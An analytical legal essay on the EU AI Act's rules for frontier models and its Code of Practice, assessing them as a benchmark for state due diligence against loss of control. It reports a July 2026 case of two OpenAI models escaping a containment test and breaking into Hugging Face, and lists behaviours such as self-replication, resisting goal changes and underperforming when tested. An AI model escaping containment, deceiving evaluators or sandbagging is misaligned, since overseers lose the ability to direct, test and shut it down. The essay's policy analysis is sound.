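# The EU's rules for the most advanced AI models as a measure of whether a state is preventing loss of control

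## What the EU rules are and what they mean by loss of control

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. Social scoring is among the banned practices, CV-sorting software counts as high-risk, and most other systems pose little or no risk. A separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. These rules apply to the model itself, however it is later used.

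The EU rules add special duties for the most capable models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess the risk that people lose control of the model. The EU rules could therefore serve as a measure of what any state should be doing to prevent loss of control.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

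The Act binds every "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, for money or for free. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States as well as Mistral in France.

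All providers have some fairly light paperwork. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The duties that bear on loss of control come in Article 55 and apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision from a non-profit that works on AI risk, has four of them. In outline, the provider must:

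- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
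- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

The law contains little else on the subject. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable. When the Code came out, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise complained that the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without settling what that means in practice.

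The Code fills the gap and has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter (from here on "the Code") is only for the few that offer the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other providers, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

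The four duties apply to every provider in scope, including those that refuse to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard requested by the Commission. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Code is therefore one detailed way to meet the duties, and its exact legal weight will matter only once the AI Office tries to enforce it.

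### What makes a risk systemic

"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Finally, its effects must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

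*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) criticises the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. It compares the Act with financial regulation, where the term comes from. In finance, a systemic risk is one that can bring down a whole system, usually because failures cascade from one institution to the next, and the sophistication of any single bank has little to do with it. The paper argues that discrimination, manipulation and false output from ordinary models can do damage on a similar scale, and that the Act has no good reason to exclude those cases.

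The objection is weaker for loss of control. Behaviours that would make a model hard to control, such as evading oversight or improving itself, take considerable ability, so it is reasonable to look for them first in the strongest models. But Hacker and colleagues also argue that the Act overlooks the risk from interactions among many AI agents, and this criticism does apply to loss of control. Several models that are manageable individually could be unmanageable together. The Code partly addresses this by listing collusion and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, but it treats them as features of the one model under assessment.

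Neither Article 3(65) nor Article 55 of the Act mentions loss of control. The closest the Act comes is recital 110, a paragraph of its explanatory preamble, which the European Commission cites for "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models as an example of systemic risk. The definition that makes the EU rules interesting as a measure is therefore in the voluntary Code. A provider that has not signed the Code must still assess possible systemic risks, and the recital gives the AI Office good grounds to insist that control is one of them, but the provider could dispute what "control" covers.

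### Loss of control in the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code with a statement from its drafters, has an appendix of four "specified systemic risks". Signatories must assess all four for each model in scope, in addition to any others they find:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to bring about;
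- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This danger comes from the model's own behaviour, whereas the dangers of weapons, cyber-attacks and manipulation come mostly from people misusing a model.

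The definition concerns people's ability to control a model, so control can be lost before anyone is harmed. Because it uses the word "or", the definition can cover a model that its operators can still switch off but can no longer reliably direct. The word "reliably" sets a fairly high standard, because a shutdown command that works nine times out of ten would not meet it.

In one example from July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, escaped a test that should have contained them and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) recounts the episode in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that it came only days before the EU's enforcement powers began. Even if OpenAI could still turn the models off, it could not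 count on them to stay inside the test, and on a plain reading of the Code that is already a failure to direct them reliably. A much more serious case would be a model that copied itself onto outside computers where nobody at the company could reach it.

The Code also lists possible sources of loss of control. The model's aims may diverge from what people intend or value. It may copy itself, improve itself, seek power, resist changes to its goals, or build and improve other AI without human involvement. The list also includes "self-reasoning", a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation, including whether someone is testing it. Another item is "deception", behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, such as when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Tests meant to reveal the danger would then be uninformative, which makes loss of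 control harder to assess than most industrial risks.

The Code's definition of loss of control concerns control over *a model*, which limits its use as a yardstick. Some people use the term for a more gradual process, in which governments and firms hand over so many decisions to AI that people no longer steer events, even though each model would obey a shutdown command. The Code's definition does not easily cover this. Its narrowness is probably an advantage for a company that has to assess one product, since the company can test whether it is able to direct and stop its own model.

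### The cycle a signatory must follow

A signatory to the Code has to write two kinds of document. In the Framework, the company sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risks in general. In the Model Report, it justifies to the AI Office why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. Measure 1.2 sets out the cycle the company follows between the two.

The company begins by identifying the model's systemic risks and writing scenarios for each. For loss of control, a scenario might describe how the model could copy itself out of the company's servers. The company then gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works through how the scenario might unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with criteria it has set in its Framework. These include risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk that trigger stated safeguards or a halt. If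 the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, the company may proceed. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the process, starting with identification.

The company must complete the full cycle before it places the model on the market, and it normally gives the AI Office the Model Report by then. Afterwards it keeps monitoring the model and runs lighter tests at set points. It repeats the full cycle if something substantially undermines its earlier reasoning, such as a serious incident or a jump in the model's abilities. For a company's most capable models, the Code also requires an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

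The Code requires at several points that a company's methods be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers accept as best practice. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, without amendments to the text. It also leaves much to the judgement of the company and, ultimately, the regulator.

### Who wrote the Code, and when the duties began

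Thirteen independent experts with backgrounds in computer science, AI governance and law drafted the code of practice. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's announcement of the first draft in November 2024. Three of the groups dealt with systemic risk: one with assessing it, one with technical safeguards and one with governance.

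Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, other industry, civil society and universities, according to the European Commission. The chairs then revised the text through successive drafts and rounds of comment, with separate workshops for the providers the rules would bind. The code was due under Article 56 by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

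In their accompanying statement, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter, judging their own work, call it the best framework of its kind in the world and "a starting point for global standards". CSET was more reserved about its global effect but found that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing in mid-2025. Companies had ample chance during the drafting to object to anything they could not carry out, which suggests that the demands are feasible, and perhaps also that they are softer than they might have been. Governments outside the EU did not negotiate the text, and although international observers followed the work, this did not amount to consent. A case for holding other states to the Code's standard therefore has to rest on something other than their agreement.

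The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

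The EU amended the Act just before the grace period ended. The new regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, gives companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that it does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. In Articles 51 to 56, it rewrites only one paragraph, which now makes the Commission responsible for assessing whether a code covers the duties and publishing the result.

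The EU's enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By early December 2026 the EU had held these powers for four months, so there is a detailed text to judge but very little record of how it is applied.

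### Duties on companies and duties on states

The EU duties fall on providers, which at the frontier are companies, although the Act's definition would also include a public authority that develops a model and places it on the market. Under international law, the duty to prevent harm falls on states. This duty, known as due diligence, requires reasonable efforts, so a state is not responsible merely because harm occurred.

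The Code's commitments are made by companies, so they cannot be treated as commitments of a government. A careful company might follow every measure in the Code while based in a country with no rules on AI, and the country would deserve no credit for it. A company might also break sound rules, and the state would have a fair defence if it had the means to find out and used them. The EU is a union of states, but in this field the Commission does the work that a national regulator would do elsewhere. The EU and any state compared with it should therefore be measured by the rules they set for companies and how they apply them.

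## Setting the measure: what reasonable prevention asks of a state

No treaty sets out what a state must do to keep people in control of advanced AI models, but international law contains a general duty to prevent harm, known as due diligence. Over the past 150 years, arbitrators and judges have applied it to warships, smelter fumes, pulp mills and greenhouse gases. Their decisions show fairly clearly how a careful government handles a dangerous activity on its territory. It is much less clear that the duty binds states on AI, so the cases are more useful for setting standards of reasonable conduct than for proving that a state has broken the law.

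### Where due diligence comes from

The classic case on due diligence arose from the American Civil War, when shipyards in neutral Britain built the *Alabama* and other cruisers for the Confederacy. The United States later claimed compensation. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, describes the dispute in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). In the arbitration of 1872, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted care in proportion to the stakes and to the power of the state concerned. The tribunal leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

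A government therefore cannot defend itself simply by showing that it followed its own law. Otherwise, a state with no rules on advanced AI models would have a complete defence.

Later cases extended the duty to pollution and safety. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that drifted from a smelter into Washington State. In 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds two conditions in that judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing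 or reducing it.

A state can also fail to exercise due diligence when a company causes the harm. In 1986 chemicals from the Swiss firm Sandoz polluted the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged in its dispute with Germany that it had lacked due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

### The articles of 2001

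The Commission's articles set out a procedure based on these cases. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. Loss of control fits the second description fairly well.

The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk. In outline, it has to:

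- identify dangerous activities, including those that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous;
- require government authorisation in advance, both for new activities and for major changes to existing ones, and bring activities already under way into the same system;
- base its decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad;
- notify the states likely to be affected, give them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding;
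- consult those states if they ask, although they have no veto;
- monitor the activity and step in if the operator breaks the terms, if necessary by withdrawing the authorisation.

The state does not have to do all this work itself. Operators normally carry out the risk assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will name an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Where private firms run the activity, the state's task is to set up a regulatory framework and apply it.

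The level of care is "that expected of a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to monitor activities. The level rises with the danger. The Commission uses "ultrahazardous" for activities that rarely go wrong but would do grave damage if they did. A state is expected to take much more care in making policy for these activities and to enforce it much more vigorously.

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. They still carry some weight in court. The International Court of Justice quoted the Commission's commentary in 2025 when it explained why it expects more from states with greater resources.

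### What the Court added in 2010 and 2025

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a dispute over mills on the Uruguayan side of a shared river, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties because it had not co-operated properly with Argentina and the joint river commission as the projects developed. The Court found no breach of Uruguay's substantive duties to protect the environment. A state can therefore breach its procedural duties even if nobody proves that damage followed. Most of the failures an assessor can hope to find on loss of control are of this kind, since the worst harm has not happened.

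Under the judgment, a state must also do more than pass laws. Due diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and administrative control over both public and private operators. The Court added that a state has not been diligent if it plans works that could harm the river without first assessing their impact, but it left the content of the assessment to each state. McIntyre points out in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the Court also linked notifying the neighbouring state to meeting the duty of due diligence.

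The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the duty fifteen years later, in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one was unanimous and lawyers expect it to be influential. The Court confirmed that due diligence is a duty of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm as far as possible, but it does not have to succeed. It needs a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and it must be vigilant enough to make the system work.

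The Court called the standard for protecting the climate "stringent", reasoning that climate change threatens every state, that the risk is general and urgent, and that science has established it beyond dispute. In general, a state has to do more when the harm is more probable and more serious. The Court never explained what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one, as Ridings observes in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025), a talk to European governments' legal advisers. Ridings is the lawyer leading the Commission's current work on due diligence.

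Loss of control shares some of these features. A model that copied itself onto computers around the world would be a problem for every state, and probably an urgent one. But researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and no scientific body has the authority on AI that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has on the climate. This opinion is therefore weak support for applying a "stringent" standard to AI.

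Other parts of the opinion are easier to apply to AI. States must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how probable and serious a harm is, and the standard may rise as knowledge improves. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, though cost may matter. A state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", so it cannot wait for certainty. This precautionary element suits AI well because it was made for dangers that experts have good reason to take seriously but cannot yet measure.

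The Court also requires states to consider current international standards, which can include decisions of treaty bodies and recommended technical norms. These standards need not be binding, so a voluntary code could in principle count. But the Court had internationally agreed standards in mind, and the EU's Code is not one.

### The argument from one jurisdiction's law

The case for using the EU rules as a measure has four premises:

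1. It is foreseeable that loss of control could do serious harm across borders.
2. Feasible measures exist to reduce the risk.
3. A major jurisdiction already requires them.
4. A state that does much less must explain why.

If these hold, the EU rules are evidence of what a reasonable state can do, though they are not law outside the EU. Domestic courts reason similarly about accidents. When American judges decide whether a firm acted reasonably, they treat what other firms do as evidence, but not as conclusive.

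Foreseeability is the easiest premise to defend. The International Law Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, adds in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) that the more technologically capable a state is, the more it should know. The AI Act's preamble mentions problems of control, and the escape of two OpenAI models from a test in July 2026 was a public example. A government with a leading AI company on its territory can hardly claim now that it was unaware of the risk.

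Much would still have to happen for a model's escape from a test to become a disaster. The International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that legal causation depends on whether the link between conduct and harm is sufficiently direct and foreseeable. A long series of unexpected decisions by a model could weaken that link, and a state might then avoid paying for the damage. But the duty to prevent begins earlier, as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. The harm is therefore foreseeable enough to justify demanding precautions, even if a claim for compensation might fail.

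Some would go further and class frontier AI as ultrahazardous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, does so to make developers strictly liable (liable even without fault) for catastrophic harm. The bill is an advocacy group's draft and so is weak evidence of what governments accept, but loss of control fits the Commission's own description of ultrahazardous activities.

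The claim that feasible measures exist is only partly supported. Companies can test models, write down their reasons for releasing them, and report incidents, and their part in drafting the Code supports this. It is less clear that these steps work, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Due diligence does not require measures that always succeed, but a state could fairly decline to copy measures that achieve nothing.

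The EU also only partly requires these measures. The AI Act's four duties are binding, but most of the detail is in the voluntary Code. The EU's example is therefore stronger evidence against a state that imposes no duty to assess risk than against one that only lacks the Code's risk tiers.

A bigger difficulty is that countries outside the EU have not accepted its rules. Under the International Law Commission's articles, states should adopt "accepted international standards". The commentary quotes Principle 11 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that some countries' environmental standards may be inappropriate and too costly for others, especially developing countries. The *Alabama* ruling held that Britain could not set the international standard by its own domestic practice, and the same reasoning applies to the EU.

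The best reply is the history of environmental impact assessment. According to the International Law Commission, the United States was the first country to make these assessments a legal obligation, in the 1970s. Canada and Europe followed, and a European directive set minimum requirements in 1985. Eventually about 70 developing countries had some legislation on them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that an assessment may now be a requirement of general international law where a project could do significant harm across a border. The American Society of International Law described this as a practice that had become an obligation.

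It took around forty years, and adoption by a great many countries, for impact assessments to become a requirement of international law. In 1975, international law did not require them just because the United States did. But it would have been reasonable to point out that they were possible, and to ask why another rich country was building dams without them. The EU's rules on AI are at roughly the stage impact assessments had reached in 1975.

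They may not stay there for long. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks of AI, even as they drift apart on almost everything else. It cites laws in Brazil and South Korea and published frameworks for frontier risks in China and the United Arab Emirates. This supports the EU's case but doesn't settle it, because countries can agree about a danger without agreeing on what companies must do.

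Principle 11 applies most strongly to countries that lack money and expertise. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists factors that change the due diligence standard, which include a state's capacity, knowledge and control over the source of the harm. For now, companies train the most advanced models in a few countries, most of which have wealthy or technically strong governments. These states would struggle to argue that they lack the means to meet the EU's demands.

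The last premise, that a state doing much less must explain why, is not a rule of court procedure. Nobody could win a case against a state just by showing that the EU does more. In Pulp Mills, Argentina accused Uruguay of lacking due diligence over the mill's pollution, and it lost the point because the Court found "no conclusive evidence" for the accusation (Cariboni 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*).

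Someone comparing governments outside a courtroom can still fairly expect an explanation from the state, because it has the power to question companies on its territory and outsiders usually do not. The International Court of Justice took a similar position on climate co-operation when it said that states may not present their efforts as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

A good explanation for not adopting an EU measure might be that the state reaches the same result by other means, that it has no developers of advanced models, or that the measure has turned out not to work. Economic cost is also a legitimate reason, because the 2001 articles provide for weighing an activity's benefits to the state where it takes place against the potential harm to others, but it becomes less persuasive as the possible harm grows. Fear of falling behind a rival is a weaker reason still, since every state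 in a race could give it, and then none would take precautions.

### Does the duty reach AI at all?

All of this assumes that due diligence applies to advanced AI. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, start from the position that international law applies to AI by default, but there are serious arguments that the duty of prevention, in its demanding form, does not apply to it.

One limit is that the 2001 articles cover only harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity. The International Law Commission chose this wording to keep its subject manageable by excluding the effects of monetary and social policy. The commentary adds that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. A data centre is physical, but the danger of a model escaping has little to do with the building. On a strict reading, the articles would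 not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models, and they might not even cover a model that shut down a power grid.

This is a good reason not to apply the articles directly, but it does not limit the wider duty. That duty is much older than the articles and has never been only about pollution. Ridings traces it through the law of neutrality, the protection of foreigners, human rights and the prevention of genocide. The Court's climate opinion took its basic definition of due diligence from a genocide case. The articles can therefore supply a sensible procedure even where they do not apply as law.

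Cyberspace is a closer comparison, but states disagree about whether they have a binding duty there. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. According to UNIDIR, the group's successor said in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or another state has notified it in good faith. The successor group did not require states to monitor everything. States also still disagree about what the norm requires them to do and how much harm triggers it. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* describes differences between European and Chinese views.

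In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen warns against applying the International Court of Justice's climate standard to cyber operations. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a leading study of international law and cyber operations, found no duty to prevent or even monitor harmful activity. Jensen argues that the climate standard would force governments to watch private networks far more closely, doing some harm to human rights, and that states with little technical capacity might be unable to comply.

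These worries make sense for internet traffic, where a harmful act is hidden among billions of ordinary ones. But training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, few companies can do it, and a government can find out who they are. It can ask them for a risk assessment without reading anyone's messages. In this respect an AI developer is more like a pulp mill than a computer network, so a duty to look ahead is less intrusive.

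The resemblance makes a duty reasonable, but it cannot show that states have accepted one. Oyarzábal warns the International Law Commission that generalising rules from environmental law may distort them, and recalls that another body of international lawyers gave up a similar project for lack of a workable method. Others are nevertheless trying the Court's approach in new fields, as McGill University's *With Due Diligence* does for outer space. The Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the outcome as work in progress. Until the law is clearer, an assessor can say that a state falls short of reasonable prevention, but should be slow to say that it has broken international law.

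### Five checks and three grades

The steps in the 2001 articles and the elements in the Court's decisions overlap a good deal. For rules on advanced AI, they reduce to five checks.

| Check | Question to ask about a state | Part of due diligence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the rules reach every developer and model that could plausibly cause loss of control, at every stage when it could happen? | Identifying dangerous activities |
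| Testing | Must someone assess this particular risk with up-to-date methods before it becomes acute? | Risk assessment and the use of science |
| Decision and safeguards | Must someone decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards or stop if it is not? | Authorisation and precaution |
| Reporting | Does the state hear about dangerous incidents soon enough to act and to warn others? | Monitoring and notification |
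| Enforcement | Can the state discover a breach and make the company comply, and does it use its powers? | Vigilance in enforcement |

Coverage comes first because the other checks are of little use for a model that the rules do not reach. It is also complicated, because the EU imposes duties on companies that offer a model in its market, while a state's duty of due diligence applies mainly to dangerous activity in its territory.

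The check on decisions is whether a company that wants to go ahead with a dangerous model must answer to someone who can stop it. This is looser than the 2001 articles, which call for a government permit. A permit requirement would certainly meet this standard, but the Court did not list permits among the elements of due diligence in 2025, and a state might get the same protection by letting companies decide under supervision.

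On reporting, the articles deal with one state notifying another. A government cannot pass on a warning it never received, so the check begins with what companies must tell their own regulator. The check includes near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, because these may be the only warnings anyone gets of a loss of control.

An assessor gives each check one of three grades:

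- *Met*: the state requires what the check asks for, and a developer cannot avoid it without breaking the rules.
- *Partly met*: the state requires some of it, or words the duty so loosely that a developer could comply without really dealing with loss of control.
- *Not met*: the state leaves the matter to the goodwill of companies, or has rules that do not bear on loss of control.

The enforcement grade depends on the text of the law and on the regulator's powers, its staff and its use of those powers. A regulator that received its powers recently has had little time to use them, so an assessor should record how long it has had them.

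The grades should stay separate, because an average would let a state make up for having no enforcement by writing excellent rules on testing. The Court took a similar approach in the Pulp Mills judgment, where it found Uruguay in breach of its procedural duties even though it found no breach of its substantive ones. A state's explanation for a low grade should appear beside the grade but not change it. A poor country with no AI developers may have a good reason for "not met" on testing, but the gap will still be there if a developer moves in.

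### When a standard is workable

The five checks apply to any state, including the EU's members acting together. The EU rules are good enough to be the standard for other states only if three further conditions hold.

Two assessors working separately from the same evidence should reach the same grade. The International Court of Justice likewise calls for the elements of due diligence to be determined objectively. A reporting deadline is easy to grade because a company either met it or did not. A duty to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to grade unless someone has stated in advance what is acceptable and how to measure it.

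Other states must also be able to adopt the standard, using their own institutions to do the same job as the AI Office and the Code without having to copy them. Some of the EU's influence over foreign companies comes from the size of its market. If a small country passed identical rules, a developer could withdraw its product. A standard that works only for a very large market is therefore a poor test of whether a smaller state is being reasonable.

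Finally, meeting the standard has to lower the risk. Direct proof of this will be hard to find, because there is no record of loss-of-control disasters from which to calculate a rate. An assessor can look for indirect evidence, such as a company delaying a model because of a test result or fixing a weakness that a regulator's question exposed. If companies produce long reports but release the same models, on the same dates and with the same safeguards, as they would have without the rules, the rules are probably not preventing much.

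The first and last conditions can conflict. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations is easy for two assessors to apply consistently, but the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to whether a model could escape control. A skilled evaluator's judgement might be a much better guide, but two skilled evaluators might well disagree.

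## Checking which models and which moments are covered

The EU rules are fairly good at identifying the models that could plausibly escape human control, but much weaker at covering the times when this could happen. Timing matters more for loss of control than for most risks because a model can escape its developer's control during training or an internal test, long before it has any customers.

### How a model comes under the rules

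Article 51 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online in *General-purpose AI models*, classes a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

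A company can estimate the number of operations before it starts. For language models, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from the number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter.

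Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold of 10^25. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 1.8 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. For that much text, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The formula covers only the main training run, but Recital 111 of the Act includes all computing used to improve a model before deployment, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The 100-billion-parameter model is 10^24 operations below the threshold, a ninth of what its main run used, so extensive further training could take it over.

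The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should make their estimate before the main training run, because they have to reserve the computers by then. The notification includes the estimate and an explanation of how the company reached it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

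A company can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as test results showing that the model is well behind the leaders. The Commission will not accept the argument that a powerful model is harmless because the company has put safeguards on it. That seems right for loss of control, since otherwise a company could avoid supervision by asserting that its controls work, which is what a supervisor ought to examine. The duties continue while the Commission considers the company's case, and they end if it agrees.

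The Commission can designate models that the training-compute threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy and tools are the most relevant to loss of control, and a count of training operations does not measure either. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

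### An ageing threshold

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider thresholds based on capabilities, and give companies a fast way to contest the presumption.

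The threshold doesn't seem to have changed since. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had dropped down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Article 51.

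The more worrying error in setting the threshold would be to miss a dangerous model below it. Catching too many models leaves no gap in coverage, though it may spread the AI Office's attention thinly. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for better hardware and better algorithms, but these can justify opposite changes. The threshold may need to rise as cheaper computing lets ordinary companies pass 10^25 operations with models nobody would call advanced. But better algorithms let a company reach the same abilities with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. No single number can account for both, so the Commission's power to designate individual models matters more as the threshold ages.

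Another problem is that the Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the leading models improve. A model that could copy itself onto outside computers in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, but by then its provider might fairly argue that it is no longer among the most advanced and should leave the class. Defences may have improved enough by that time to make the model harmless, but the definition does not require the provider to show that they have. For loss of control, a fixed list of dangerous abilities would be a better test than a comparison with the leading models.

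### When the duties begin

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from these two provisions that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

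The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably adds little coverage of loss of control. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a hospital trial of a medical tool better than a safety test of a language model. If a model gets out of a test that was supposed to be sealed, as two of OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the test probably does not become real-world testing, though a court might disagree.

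Other parts of the Act clearly concern development. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the chapter as amended in July 2026, still includes development among the sources of risk in Article 55(1)(b). The duty to notify the Commission before training ends would also be odd if the Act did not cover a model until its release. LexisNexis points to a paper in which the Commission recognises that some duties, including the duty to document training and testing, relate to the development stage.

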